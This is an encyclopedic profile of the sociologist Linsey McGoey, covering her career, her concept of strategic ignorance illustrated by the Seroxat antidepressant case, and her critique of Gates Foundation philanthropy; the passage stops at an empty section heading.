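# Linsey McGoey, sociologist of ignorance and philanthropy

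## Who is Linsey McGoey, and what posts has McGoey held?

Linsey McGoey is a Canadian sociologist and a professor at the University of Essex in England. She writes about ignorance, especially how powerful people and institutions benefit from not knowing things. She also writes about philanthropy, especially giving by billionaires such as Bill Gates. She helped found the field of ignorance studies and has publicly criticized effective altruism since 2023.

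Ignorance studies is the interdisciplinary study of how people and institutions produce, maintain and use ignorance. Gross and McGoey (2015) observe in *Routledge International Handbook of Ignorance Studies* that scholars once treated ignorance simply as the absence of knowledge. A company produces ignorance, for example, when it declines to run a safety test because a bad result would oblige it to act. McGoey's term for exploiting the unknown to gain or keep power, or to escape blame, is strategic ignorance.

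Philanthrocapitalism is giving that uses business methods and is based on the belief that private profit and public benefit go together. Matthew Bishop and Michael Green popularised the term in a 2008 book subtitled *How the Rich Can Save the World*. In an interview with Déplaude and Larchet (2017), *What are Philanthropic Organizations Hiding?*, McGoey identified two ideas in it: that non-profit organisations should adopt corporate methods, and that capitalism is itself philanthropic because the growth it creates eventually benefits everyone. A donor could accept the first idea without the second, which is much stronger.

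Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Its members might compare charities by how much each spends to save one life. Many also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because future people count as much as present ones and there may be far more of them.

### Journalism and the London School of Economics

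McGoey set out to be a journalist. The fullest dated record of her education and early posts is *Ph.D. Linsey MCGOEY*, a CV from the European Forum Alpbach, which organises an annual conference in Austria. It begins with a BA in journalism and literature from Carleton University in Ottawa in 2002. She then worked for a small Ottawa newspaper, briefly as its news editor, and left that job after about four months to spend half a year in South America.

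In Quito, McGoey found unpaid work as a photographer for Narco News, an online bulletin critical of the US war on drugs, and shadowed a Bolivian reporter in the run-up to Lucio Gutiérrez's election as president of Ecuador. Narco News published a couple of her photographs but none of her articles. McGoey (2015) recalls in *From accidental to ambitious sociology* that at 24 she was "failing at the only career I ever wanted".

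McGoey was involved in politics well before she took up sociology. She told Déplaude and Larchet that she had long been active in the alterglobalisation movement, whose supporters oppose free-market globalisation and want a different international order. By the time she reached Oxford, she had followed left-wing politics for twelve or thirteen years. When she began her master's degree, she was still thinking about South American questions, such as the economic policies that the International Monetary Fund wanted Argentina to adopt. This history is relevant to her later work on philanthropy, because she came to that subject as a declared sceptic about unregulated markets.

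McGoey took a master's degree in social anthropology at the London School of Economics (LSE) in 2004. The European Forum Alpbach lists it as an MSc, though some biographies call it an MA. She then did a doctorate in sociology at LSE under Nikolas Rose. She gave up research outside the West to study a Western institution at close range, partly because the political influence of drug companies worried her. Her thesis, *The value of ignorance* (2007), examines how British regulators used ignorance and uncertainty in the dispute over whether antidepressants such as Prozac make some users suicidal.

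The LSE's record of McGoey's doctoral thesis gives the year as 2007, but the Alpbach CV dates the doctorate to 2008. The LSE record is the better evidence for the date of the thesis. Both dates could be right if McGoey finished the thesis in 2007 and the university conferred the degree in 2008, but neither source confirms this.

### Oxford, 2008 to 2010

McGoey then held two research fellowships at Oxford. The Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder, paid for the first, in the School of Geography in 2008–2009. There McGoey worked with Andrew Barry, a scholar of secrecy in corporate culture. The second was a James Martin Research Fellowship at the Saïd Business School, which the European Forum Alpbach dates to 2008–2010. The business school then had a strong group in science and technology studies, the social study of how scientific knowledge and machines are produced.

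Her second subject dates from this period. Bishop and Green's book had just come out, and its enthusiasm astonished her, as did what she saw as an uncritical attitude to philanthrocapitalism at the business school. She wanted a concrete case through which to study the idea and chose the Gates Foundation. (The first effective altruist organisations were forming in Oxford in the same years.)

McGoey kept her work on ignorance and philanthropy separate for longer than her doctorate might suggest. When Déplaude and Larchet asked why her book on the Gates Foundation did not treat foundations as producers of ignorance, she said she wanted a wide general readership. She had deliberately left out the sociological theory because the idea that a revered charity might do harm was already hard enough to get across.

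### Essex since 2010

McGoey joined the University of Essex as a lecturer in sociology in 2010. She became a senior lecturer in 2014 and a reader, the British rank just below professor, in 2017. She was promoted to professor sometime between 2017 and 2022 or 2023. The date is uncertain because the Alpbach CV stops at the readership, but she held the title by the second edition of the *Routledge International Handbook of Ignorance Studies* (Gross and McGoey, 2023), which Essex dates to 2022.

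McGoey is now head of the Department of Sociology and Criminology at the University of Essex, according to the May 2026 version of her staff page, *Professor Linsey McGoey*. The April 2024 version listed her only as professor, so she probably became head between those dates. Academic and professional staff elect the head, who manages the department's academics, according to the university's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, the sociologists' submission to the 2021 national assessment of research.

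McGoey also spent ten years helping to run, and then running, the Centre for Research in Economic Sociology and Innovation (CRESI). Economic sociology studies markets, firms, money and work as social arrangements, and examines who holds power in them. CRESI, a research centre inside the department, holds seminars, publishes working papers, hosts visiting scholars and gives doctoral students in the field a base. Its interests include pensions, forced labour, the pharmaceutical industry, tax justice and global philanthropy, and its stated outlook is critical of concentrated wealth.

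Mark Harvey founded the centre in 2007, according to the University of Essex's *Centre for Research in Economic Sociology and Innovation (CRESI)*, although the submission to the research assessment gives 2008. McGoey became co-director in 2013 and was director from 2017 to 2023. As director, by the centre's account, she hosted more than 40 seminars with speakers from Britain and abroad, widened its international collaborations and set up mentoring schemes that involved students in its events. Maitrayee Deka and Jason Sumich have led CRESI jointly since 2023. McGoey remains on the steering group, and some publishers' notes still list her as director.

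McGoey has also supervised doctoral students, six of whom completed theses between 2019 and 2025. Their subjects included opinion polling, crowdfunding, the evidence behind cervical cancer prevention, and Chinese migrant entrepreneurs in the Italian fashion trade.

### The World Health Organization and editorial posts

McGoey's work on medicines led to a role in international health policy. She was a member of a World Health Organization (WHO) expert steering group on the impact of a human rights-based approach to health, according to her publisher, Verso (*Linsey McGoey*). This approach starts from the legal right to health and shapes laws, policies and programmes around principles such as accessibility, quality, participation and accountability.

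McGoey and fifteen co-authors wrote *Women's and Children's Health* (Hunt, Bustreo and colleagues, 2013), a WHO report on rights-based laws and programmes in Nepal, Brazil, Malawi and Italy. In the summary, WHO claims "plausible evidence" that this approach contributes to better health for women and children, but does not say it has been proven to cause the improvement. In the same year, McGoey received a grant from the Economic and Social Research Council for a project on the value and ethics of randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign people to a treatment or a comparison group.

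McGoey sits on the editorial board of *Economy and Society*, which in 2007 published her first article on the "will to ignorance" in bureaucracies, and on the editorial advisory board of *Finance and Society*. She also advises the Centre for the Study of Contemporary Solidarity at the University of Vienna. From 2016 to 2019 she was a council member of the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics. She has held visiting fellowships at the LSE, Sciences Po in Paris and the Brocher Foundation.

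McGoey founded the book series Routledge Research in Ignorance Studies with Matthias Gross, a German environmental sociologist, and Michael Smithson, a psychologist at the Australian National University. Routledge lists four titles in the series, dated 2020 to 2023. Two are about refugees, one on those in Lebanon and the other on the European crisis of 2015–2016. A third is about how certain tropical diseases came to be labelled "neglected", and the fourth is a theoretical work on unintended consequences. The series is small, but its range gives some idea of what the field covers. Its editorial board is also politically mixed, and includes the libertarian legal scholar Ilya Somin and the Australian economist John Quiggin, a critic of free-market economics.

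### Books

McGoey has written two books alone and edited others:

- *An Introduction to the Sociology of Ignorance* (2014) is a collection of essays under her editorship on the limits of knowing. At least two of the chapters, including her own introduction, had appeared in *Economy and Society* in 2012.
- *Routledge International Handbook of Ignorance Studies* (2015), which she edited with Gross, is the field's main reference work. The second edition has 35 chapters, on matters as various as white ignorance about race, honey bee deaths, religious ritual and Covid-19 policy.
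- *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015) is a critique of the Gates Foundation and of philanthrocapitalism, with a history of business tycoons' charity that goes back to Andrew Carnegie.
- *The Unknowers* (2019) is about the way institutions keep out inconvenient information and profit from the ignorance that results, as Robinson (2022) puts it in *How Bill Gates Makes the World Worse Off*, an interview with McGoey for the magazine *Current Affairs*.

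The staff page also lists *Revolutionary Epistemology* (2022) as a book, but that is the title of the introductory chapter in the handbook's second edition. As of May 2026, the University of Essex listed no later book by her.

McGoey has continued to write journalism, contributing to the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Jacobin*, *Fortune* and the *Spectator*, publications with differing politics. In a February 2021 post listed on her *London Review of Books* contributor page, she treats finance as an area where discontented young workers might fight.

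### Current research

McGoey now studies how economic and religious ideas justify unequal wealth within and between countries, past and present, and how the two kinds of justification relate. An economic justification might be that the rich earned their fortunes by creating value for others, and a religious one that wealth is a blessing or a trust. Her earlier work touched on this theme. In 2018 she and the Essex sociologist Darren Thiel published an article on the "sanctification of the super-rich", and since 2017 she has also published articles on economic rent, which is income from owning or controlling something scarce, beyond what is needed to bring it into use. Landlords collect rent in this sense when they grow richer because a city grows around their land. Such fortunes are harder to defend as a reward for effort, so it matters to her argument whether economists notice rent.

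McGoey returned to the subject of rent in 2024 with a book chapter on Henry George, the nineteenth-century American economist who wanted to tax the value of land. That year she and Jana Bacevic also published an article on "liberal fatalism" during the Covid-19 pandemic, developed from a working paper they wrote in 2021. In 2025 she published a long review of Gargi Bhattacharyya's book on the future of racial capitalism and a short piece in *Finance and Society*.

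Her recent lectures focus more on religion. In September 2024 she spoke in Linz, Austria, on "Reciprism as Religion of the Future", at an event called Church of Ignorance. In 2025 she gave keynotes in Wales, on love and hate in a polarised world, and in Cork, on what she calls "primaculture collapse". She also gave a keynote that June to market researchers in Stockholm, titled "The Market as Master Oracle".

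## What does McGoey mean by strategic ignorance, and what evidence supports it?

McGoey uses "strategic ignorance" to mean exploiting unknowns for power or to escape blame. Arnold quotes her fuller definition in *Oracles, ignorance and expertise*, a review of *The Unknowers*. Strategic ignorance can be defensive, when people use unknowns to avoid liability for something they have already done, or offensive, when they create or magnify unknowns to win support for something they want to do. For example, a government might stress how little anyone knows about a foreign threat to win support for its plans.

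Strategic ignorance differs from a simple lack of knowledge, which does not have to benefit anyone. Doctors before germ theory did not know why wounds went septic, and their ignorance served no one. McGoey's definition counts ignorance as strategic when someone exploits it, even if they did not cause it.

Strategic ignorance also differs from lying. A liar knows the truth and states something else, while a manager who has deliberately avoided seeing the accounts can truthfully deny knowing about a fraud. McGoey does not always keep to this distinction. Her examples in an interview with the magazine New Humanist include efforts by Monsanto and ExxonMobil to hide evidence of environmental harm, and a company has to know about evidence to hide it. *The Unknowers* is stricter, in a passage that Arnold quotes: "Secrecy hides; strategic ignorance creates". It creates a plausible reason to think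 that no problem exists and that nobody needs to investigate.

McGoey's concept is closest to agnotology, the term the Stanford historian Robert Proctor uses for the study of how ignorance comes about. Its best-known subject is manufactured doubt, such as the tobacco industry's campaign to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. Proctor's scheme also includes ignorance that, as Fernández Pinto explains, grows passively out of decisions about who does science, where, and on what questions. The essays in Proctor and Schiebinger's *Ignorance Unmasked* (2025) range from climate science and the gun industry to military trauma. McGoey's concept overlaps with Proctor's idea of ignorance as a deliberate ploy, but she is at least as interested in organisations that keep themselves ignorant as in those that mislead the public. She also thinks the usual focus on tobacco, drug and food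 companies has drawn attention away from governments and judges.

Other scholars use the phrase differently. Behavioural economists and psychologists usually mean a person's avoidance of uncomfortable facts, for example by not opening a bank statement. The philosophical essay *Strategic ignorance* starts from Charles Mills's work on race and examines how ignorance can have strategic uses within a racial order. McGoey claims only to have brought the phrase into sociology, in 2007.

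### The Seroxat case

McGoey developed the idea by studying antidepressants, and the case she has documented most closely is Seroxat, the British brand name of paroxetine. The drug is sold as Paxil in North America and belongs to the same class as Prozac. Its maker, SmithKline Beecham, later merged into GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). British regulators never licensed Seroxat for patients under 18, but doctors could prescribe it to them and often did.

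The company ran two trials in depressed adolescents in the 1990s. In Study 329, conducted in the United States from 1993 to 1996, paroxetine worked no better than a placebo. In Study 377, conducted in Europe, South America and elsewhere, the placebo worked better than the drug. These results come from a confidential 1998 company document obtained by CMAJ (2004), the Canadian Medical Association's journal. The company's medical affairs team judged the trials too weak to support an application for use in children. It advised managing the release of the data "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact", and thought it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trials had not shown the drug to work.

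Study 329 was published in 2001. Its authors concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression, but their own figures included serious cases of emotional lability, a category that covers suicidal thoughts and gestures. There were five such cases among 93 patients on paroxetine and one among 89 on placebo. According to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, GSK ran at least five paroxetine trials in children and adolescents and published only this one.

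Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) received the trial papers in May 2003. By then about 7,000 under-18s were taking Seroxat, according to the legal blog Head of Legal, and GSK was planning to apply for a licence to treat children. In June the MHRA advised doctors not to prescribe the drug to under-18s, because suicidal behaviour was between 1.5 and 3.2 times as common in children on Seroxat as in those on placebo.

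So about five years passed between the company's document and the regulator's warning. In *MHRA did they fail to prosecute GSK* (2009), the campaigner Bob Fiddaman summarises McGoey's article on the case and reports more than 32,000 Seroxat prescriptions to British children in 1999 alone, though one child may have received several. McGoey and her co-author wrote that they did not know how many under-18s, "if any", had killed themselves because of the drug, but that earlier disclosure might have prevented deaths.

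### Why no prosecution followed

The MHRA investigated GSK for four and a half years and went through more than a million pages of evidence. On 6 March 2008 it announced that there would be no prosecution. Government prosecutors saw no realistic prospect of a conviction, according to the official statement in Healthy Life Essex's *GlaxoSmithKline narrowly escapes criminal prosecution* (2008).

The reason was a possible gap in the law. Every drug company had to employ a specialist to keep the regulator informed, and that specialist committed an offence by failing to pass on information relevant to a medicine's risks and benefits. The MHRA's lawyers thought that this duty might cover only a drug's normal conditions of use, and they took "normal" to mean licensed. Seroxat had no licence for children, so the company might not have had to report its trials in children, even though they produced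 the most important data on the drug's safety for them.

Head of Legal disputes this reading. European law made the specialist responsible for reporting any information relevant to risks and benefits. If thousands of children take a drug, treating children is one of its normal uses, whatever the licence covers. The label at the time also said only that use in children was "not recommended", which is weaker than a ban.

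Investigators also had trouble getting evidence from people, because GSK staff declined to attend interviews under caution. In a reply that Fiddaman (2008) published, the MHRA later said it could have arrested individual suspects but saw nothing to gain, because their solicitors had made clear that they would not answer questions.

McGoey and the legal scholar Emily Jackson analysed the decision in *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* (2009). Besides the gap in the law, they pointed to the MHRA's incentives. The agency depends on licensing fees, competes for them with other European regulators, and wants to protect its reputation. The MP Paul Flynn had similar worries and proposed a parliamentary motion, *Seroxat* (2008), which criticised the agency's "gullibility" and raised possible conflicts of interest, since its chairman and several senior employees had done paid work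 for GSK.

These incentives are real, but they do not show why the case collapsed. Prosecutors made the decision on legal advice, and the MHRA had warned doctors within weeks of receiving the data. The Independent's *Drugs giant attacked over dangers of anti-depressant drug* (2008) reported that the public health minister, Dawn Primarolo, promised legislation on the day of the announcement. An amendment followed in October.

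GSK (2008) denied withholding anything. It had run nine paediatric studies over eight years, with no suicides in any of them, and said that the increased risk emerged only when it analysed all the data together. This defence is reasonable on the suicide risk. Even if paroxetine had no effect on such events, a gap as large as five cases against one would turn up about one time in five in groups of this size, so Study 329 alone could not have settled the matter. The defence does not address the drug's failure to work, which the company's own staff had recorded in 1998, or explain why nobody pooled the results sooner.

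Later events have favoured GSK's critics. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle American civil and criminal charges, including unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents. A 2015 reanalysis of Study 329 found the drug "ineffective and unsafe" for that age group. The journal that published the original paper attached an expression of concern to it in September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge has since dismissed a lawsuit seeking to force a retraction, the site reports in *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

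### How an organisation gains from not knowing

The 1998 document makes GSK's conduct over efficacy look like secrecy. McGoey's more original claim is about the regulator. *On the will to ignorance in bureaucracy* (2007), which draws on interviews with British psychiatrists and health analysts, describes a "will to ignorance" inside regulatory agencies that undermines their official aims. The phrase comes from Nietzsche, who argued in *Beyond Good and Evil* that the will to knowledge rests on a more powerful will to ignorance.

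McGoey's doctoral thesis gives two reasons why an agency might work against its own purpose. The first is liability. A regulator that admits it knew about a danger must explain why it did not act, so being able to call the evidence unclear gives it a defence. She concluded from interviews with expert advisers to the MHRA that regulators had used this defence to excuse their failure to disclose the harms of these antidepressants when they first learned of them. The second reason is authority. Uncertainty creates a demand for someone to resolve it, and the job often goes to the body that declared the matter uncertain. An agency can therefore gain standing from a controversy, even if its own inaction prolonged it.

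*The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012) applies the argument to a different drug and country, examining the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision to license Ketek, a Sanofi-Aventis antibiotic that researchers linked to liver failure. McGoey found doctors, regulators and the manufacturer competing to claim they had known least, whereas experts are usually expected to compete over who knows most. Once a drug has harmed people, having known about its risks is a liability, so each party would rather have been deceived than negligent.

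*The Unknowers* returns to antidepressants and the FDA, and Arnold credits McGoey with not reducing the case to malice. The agency had come to depend on industry money and had a reputation for competence to defend, and its testing routines had missed the side effects. Managers resisted the later evidence and even punished staff who protested. The punishments are the best evidence of strategy in this account, because an agency that does not know something has no reason to punish people who try to tell it.

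### *The Unknowers*: from the courtroom to the free market

*The Unknowers* (2019) extends the claim from drug regulation to modern power in general. It starts with the "Ostrich Instruction", an informal name for the legal principle that people cannot escape guilt by deliberately avoiding knowledge of their crimes. McGoey dates its use in the courts to the 1860s. Prosecutors used the principle against executives of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. McGoey regards Enron as an exception, arguing that American authorities rarely convict white-collar offenders and that US courts increasingly accept ignorance of the law as an excuse in complicated tax and financial cases.

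Rupert Murdoch, who ran the parent company of the *News of the World*, offered a defence of this kind in 2011. When it emerged that the paper's journalists had illegally intercepted the phone messages of politicians and other prominent people, he claimed to have known nothing about it. McGoey again analyses the regulator's role most closely. The agency learned of the illegal activity but had too little money and staff to take on a media empire, and it chose not to pursue the most serious allegations to protect its own survival.

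McGoey blames the agency's weakness on the belief that markets regulate themselves, and much of the book is a history of that belief. She argues that later economists made Adam Smith into a champion of the free market by ignoring what he wrote about regulation and equality, and calls this "perhaps the greatest academic hoax in modern western history". She says Britain and the United States grew rich through trade protection, state intervention and the exploitation of workers abroad. She also brings back writers whom economists neglected, especially Mary Wollstonecraft.

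In the book, McGoey uses the term "oracular power" for the ability to shape agreement about where knowledge ends and ignorance begins. Before the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, tenants knew about the building's dangers, but experts' assurances carried more weight. McGoey uses Grenfell to argue against proposals, such as those of the philosopher Jason Brennan, to give better-informed citizens more say in elections. She argues that experts have blind spots too, which differ from other people's only in being more respectable.

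### Micro-ignorance, macro-ignorance and economic rent

McGoey distinguishes micro-ignorance, an individual act of ignoring, from macro-ignorance, the structural blind spot that forms when such acts accumulate and that makes further acts of ignoring easier. This connects a single official's evasion with a whole society's false belief. She set out the distinction in *The Unknowers* and returned to it in *Micro-Ignorance and Macro-Ignorance in the Social Sciences* (2020).

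McGoey's example in New Humanist is a bribery investigation into the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. She says Tony Blair, then prime minister, pressed the attorney general to halt it; the official reason was national security. In her terms, halting the investigation was micro-ignorance, and it helped preserve a form of macro-ignorance, the belief that Western governments are less corrupt than those of poorer countries. Her claim that Western governments are "just as corrupt" and merely better at hiding it goes well beyond what one case can show.

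In *Hiding the Rentier Elephant in Plain Sight* (2021), McGoey argues that economists lost sight of economic rent. Early nineteenth-century economists such as David Ricardo treated a landlord's rent as a distinct kind of income. By 1900 many economists had adopted a theory in which land, labour and capital each earn what they add to production. Under that theory, rent looks like any other return, so it is harder to ask whether a fortune was earned.

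This is a good illustration of macro-ignorance, because no economist has to hide anything. Students learn a theory that does not treat rent as a separate category and then pass it on. It is a weaker illustration of strategy, because economists may have adopted the newer theory for explaining more, and the idea of rent did not disappear entirely. Since the 1960s and 1970s, economists have written a great deal about "rent-seeking", the pursuit of income through political favours such as import licences. In that work they tend to blame governments more than owners, which gives McGoey's complaint some support.

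### The handbook and later research

Sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers had been writing about ignorance separately. The two editions of the *Routledge International Handbook of Ignorance Studies* brought their work together and gave them a common name and a work to cite. The handbook's breadth also made it easier to study ignorance without assuming that it is always a defect. McGoey still calls ignorance studies an "emerging subfield" in the book review *Hopeful Ignorance*.

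Researchers who study organisations have made the most direct use of the concept of strategic ignorance. Van Portfliet and Fanchini (2023), in *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*, accept McGoey's definition but find existing methods poorly suited to studying it in workplaces. They propose looking at "boundary objects", things that different groups share but understand differently, and test the idea on their own experiences.

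Essén and Alvesson (2026), in *Juggling ambiguity in sustained ignoring work*, studied a university where people dismissed repeated warnings over a long period. They found that ignoring the warnings took continual effort. People sought some kinds of knowledge and avoided others, stressed ambiguity at some times and played it down at others, and had to justify this to themselves as well as to outsiders. The study supports McGoey's view that ignorance can be active. It also makes the people who practise it look less calculating, since they had to keep persuading themselves and were not simply carrying out a plan.

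### Reviewers and Slavoj Žižek

Reviewers of *The Unknowers* liked its cases. Shaw (2021), in *Linsey, McGoey, (2019) The Unknowers*, called it "a stimulating and provocative read" with insights for community work. Arnold found the chapters on phone hacking and drug regulation convincing and the vocabulary promising, but objected that McGoey writes both as an activist who wants to settle scores with the political right and as a sociologist who knows that the comparisons are too simple. Arnold also found that the concepts from the second chapter contribute little to the later ones. Arnold's most serious criticism is that the book moves between deliberate ignorance and the kind that comes from following ordinary rules, and so risks suggesting that an elite can arrange knowledge as it likes. Shaw's review supports this criticism, since Shaw takes the book to be about truths that someone has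 "deliberately distorted".

During the Covid-19 pandemic, The Philosophical Salon published an exchange between McGoey and the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who had written about a growing "will not to know too much" about the virus. McGoey objected to the "we" in Žižek's essay, which in her view made everyone equally guilty. President Trump, who spoke of asking officials to slow down testing, had power over what other people could know, while people who refused to wear masks did not. Some of those who refused distrusted medicine partly because drug companies have a legal right to keep data confidential, so the companies' strategic ignorance had helped to cause these people's confusion.

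Žižek replied that McGoey had misread the essay. He said that "we" all witness the will to ignorance, but that he had never claimed we all give in to it. He added that people who deny the pandemic rarely feel ignorant and tend to think they have inside knowledge, while many more people know the facts and act as if they did not. His last and most damaging point was that those in power "also don't know", because they believe their own ideology, and that the ignorance of the oppressed is part of their way of life and not just imposed on them.

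Each had a case on the wording. Žižek did write of a choice "we all have to make", but saying that everyone faces a choice does not imply that everyone is at fault. McGoey is right that a president's refusal to know does more harm than a citizen's. Her concept of macro-ignorance can also cover rulers who believe their own myths, but calling their ignorance strategic makes less sense the more sincerely they believe them.

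### Can anyone tell strategic ignorance from the innocent kind?

Benefit alone is weak evidence of strategic ignorance, because an organisation can profit from ignorance it did nothing to bring about. The US Supreme Court set a stricter test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

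The Seroxat case meets these conditions only in part. GSK's staff already knew that the two trials had failed to show a benefit, so they were not ignorant on that point. On the suicide risk, a critic would need to show that someone at the company suspected the danger and put off pooling the data, which the 1998 document does not establish. For the MHRA, the critic would need to show that officials had suspicions and chose not to ask. McGoey's interviews with the agency's advisers are the right kind of evidence for this, although people who look back on a scandal have reasons to shift blame.

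The general theory is harder to test. McGoey told New Humanist that strategic ignorance "works all the time", but later in the interview she conceded that nobody knows how often it works, because the most successful cases "can never be detected". Researchers can study only the cases that came to light, which are by definition at least partial failures. And if a lack of evidence can count as a sign of success, no number of examples of honest organisations could refute the claim that strategic ignorance rules the world.

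Narrower versions of McGoey's theory could be tested and found false. If she is right about incentives, regulators funded by industry fees should ask for unfavourable data less often than regulators funded by taxes, and agencies should commission fewer safety studies where the law punishes knowledge more heavily than neglect. Her own evidence comes mainly from case studies, interviews and the history of ideas, which are better for showing how strategic ignorance works than how common it is. An accusation against a named person is easier to check, because the accused can show that they did look into the matter or had no reason to suspect anything. McGoey has since made such an accusation against William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism.

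## Why does McGoey object to billionaire philanthropy, and what do its defenders answer?

Before the dispute with MacAskill, McGoey reached a wide audience as a critic of Bill Gates. The Gates Foundation, founded in 2000, works mainly on global health, development in poor countries and American schools. When McGoey published *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015), the foundation had an endowment of $42 billion and spent about $3 billion a year.

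### The case for philanthrocapitalism

Matthew Bishop recalls in *Still seeking good billionaires* that he coined the word "philanthrocapitalism" in a 2006 special report for *The Economist*. Later that year, Warren Buffett announced that he would give away most of his fortune through the Gates Foundation. Bishop regarded the announcement as the movement's founding moment, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Philanthrocapitalism*.

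Bishop and Michael Green argue that rich donors can take risks that governments cannot. Because donors don't need to win elections or make a profit, they can pay for research into malaria or tuberculosis, which drug companies neglect because the patients are poor. KFF's *Foreign Policy Examines ‘Philanthrocapitalism’ Trend* summarises an article in which Bishop and Green call Gates "the leader of the pack". Bishop defends such donors on the condition that they are open about what they do and answer for their results. He adds that they must be "brutally honest" with themselves, because philanthropy has no simple measure of success.

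McGoey (2012), in *Philanthrocapitalism and its critics*, disputes that philanthrocapitalism is new. She traces it to the eighteenth-century view that trade calms political conflict and that people serve the public good by enriching themselves. In the interview with Robinson, she credits the Harvard management writers Michael Porter and Mark Kramer with reviving the idea in the 1990s as the "win-win" solution. This history weakens the claim that philanthrocapitalism is new more than the claim that it works.

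McGoey makes four independent claims against billionaire philanthropy. She argues that large donors are not accountable to voters, that their giving can deepen inequality by protecting the economic system that made them rich, that some charitable money goes to profit-making companies, and that governments pay for much of what passes for private generosity.

### Donors whom nobody elected

The WHO is supposed to answer to its member governments. McGoey reported in Jacobin's *The Philanthropy Hustle* (2015) that the Gates Foundation gave it more than $300 million in 2013, more than any government did. The foundation supplied about 10% of the WHO's revenue and had three trustees, Bill Gates, Melinda Gates and Buffett, according to *Good Intentions*, The New Republic's review of McGoey's book. McGoey quotes the journalist Laurie Garrett, who wrote in 2012 that the WHO announced few policies before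 foundation staff had informally vetted them.

Small charities feel the imbalance too. *Does the Gates Foundation do more harm than good?* (Africa Is Country, 2015) describes how a friend of the writer, from a small HIV and human rights group, got five minutes with the foundation's HIV team. The team asked about the group's "competitive advantage", and the friend left doubting that they had understood the group's work.

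The size of the WHO grants is documented, but their effect on policy is harder to establish. Garrett's remark is one observer's judgement, and the two organisations may simply agree on many issues. Comparing the WHO's priorities before and after it received the foundation's money would be a better test. McGoey also told Robinson that these grants were "peanuts" compared with the World Bank's spending on health. That is compatible with her complaint, because a modest sum can give a donor a lot of influence over an organisation with a small budget.

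The foundation sometimes corrects itself. It gave up a $2 billion programme to create small schools, and McGoey gives it credit for this, as Philanthropy Roundtable notes in its otherwise hostile review, *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2016). But parents and voters had no power to force that decision.

### Patents, taxes and inequality

Gates's defence of patents is McGoey's best example of giving that protects the source of a fortune. Microsoft grew rich on intellectual property, and she thinks this shaped the Gates Foundation's policy on medicines. The foundation had devoted $2.5 billion to HIV and AIDS, but humanitarian workers complain in her book that it put prevention, including the search for a vaccine, ahead of cheap generic drugs for people who already had the virus. The foundation replies that it is better placed than governments to take the risks of vaccine research. This is the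 same argument that Bishop and Green make. McGoey told Robinson that the foundation eventually accepted a waiver of vaccine patents during the Covid-19 pandemic, but that she had never heard Gates himself accept it.

The New Republic objects that McGoey never proves that Bill or Melinda Gates want to profit from their charity: "Instead, she insinuates." For example, the book describes a programme, paid for by the foundation, that helped small farmers sell fruit to Coca-Cola. The foundation's trust held shares in Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, which held shares in Coca-Cola. A rise in Coca-Cola's share price would enrich the trust, but the trust exists to give its money away.

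McGoey's claim does not depend on Gates being greedy, however. He may sincerely believe that patents serve everyone, but with billions of dollars behind it, that belief can still narrow the policies that governments consider. By the end of the book, McGoey herself calls elite philanthropists "earnest people".

In *Charismatic violence and the sanctification of the super-rich*, McGoey and Thiel criticise Gates for rejecting the economist Thomas Piketty's proposal for a global wealth tax. Gates argued that a rich person who lives lavishly should pay more tax than one who invests in companies or gives to charity. He prefers a progressive tax on consumption to higher taxes on capital, though he supports the estate tax.

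McGoey and Thiel also suggest why giving might weaken demands for such taxes. Because giving is voluntary and paying tax is not, a billionaire's donation looks like a sacrifice, and admirers come to see the fortune as a sign of special gifts. They call the resulting justification a "theodicy of privilege", borrowing from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. (A theodicy was originally an explanation of why God permits suffering.) They use "charismatic violence" to describe how admired donors help to keep a harmful social order in place. This is plausible, but they offer no survey or experiment showing that admiring donors makes people less willing to tax them.

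Their evidence on inequality is weak. They write that two decades of top-heavy philanthropy have at best left inequality unaltered and at worst made it worse. But by the figures they cite, the gap in average income between the richest countries and African ones grew from 5 to 1 in 1870 to 13 to 1 in 1950 and 18 to 1 in 2003, so most of the widening came before the Gates Foundation existed. McGoey accuses the foundation of confusing correlation with causation, and the same complaint applies here. McGoey is more careful in the book, writing only that philanthrocapitalism "might be inadvertently compounding" inequalities, in a line quoted by Giving Compass.

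### Grants to Mastercard and other companies

The claim about companies is the easiest to check, because the grants are public. In 2014 the Gates Foundation announced a three-year, $11 million grant to Mastercard to set up a "lab" in Nairobi for bringing financial services to people without them. Mastercard, which had made a $3.1 billion profit the year before, did not have to repay the grant. McGoey, Thiel and West (2018), in *Philanthrocapitalism and crimes of the powerful*, argue that philanthrocapitalism is new more for its direct subsidies to large corporations than for the scale of its giving.

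The Gates Foundation gave Scholastic, an educational publisher, $4,463,541 in 2011 to help teachers adopt the Common Core, a set of American school standards that the foundation also promoted. McGoey asks why this counts as charity when the standards create demand for new textbooks and tests. American law allows a foundation to fund a company if the money serves a charitable purpose. A press officer for the foundation told her that a charitable objective "does not preclude revenue generating activity", and that the foundation has procedures to make sure companies spend the grants only for that purpose.

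McGoey worries more about the precedent than about the sums involved. She accepts that the vast majority of the $33 billion the foundation had given away by 2015 went to non-profit organisations, and the Mastercard grant was about 0.03% of that total.

Whether the grant was a waste depends on what Mastercard would have done without it. The company said the money let it enter markets that "may otherwise be commercially unviable". McGoey treats this as an admission that the grant was a subsidy, but it is also the usual justification for a grant. The $11 million benefited poor Kenyans if no company would have served them without it, but mostly helped Mastercard's shareholders if the company would have come anyway. McGoey was writing only a year into the project and had no results to report.

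### Governments as philanthropists

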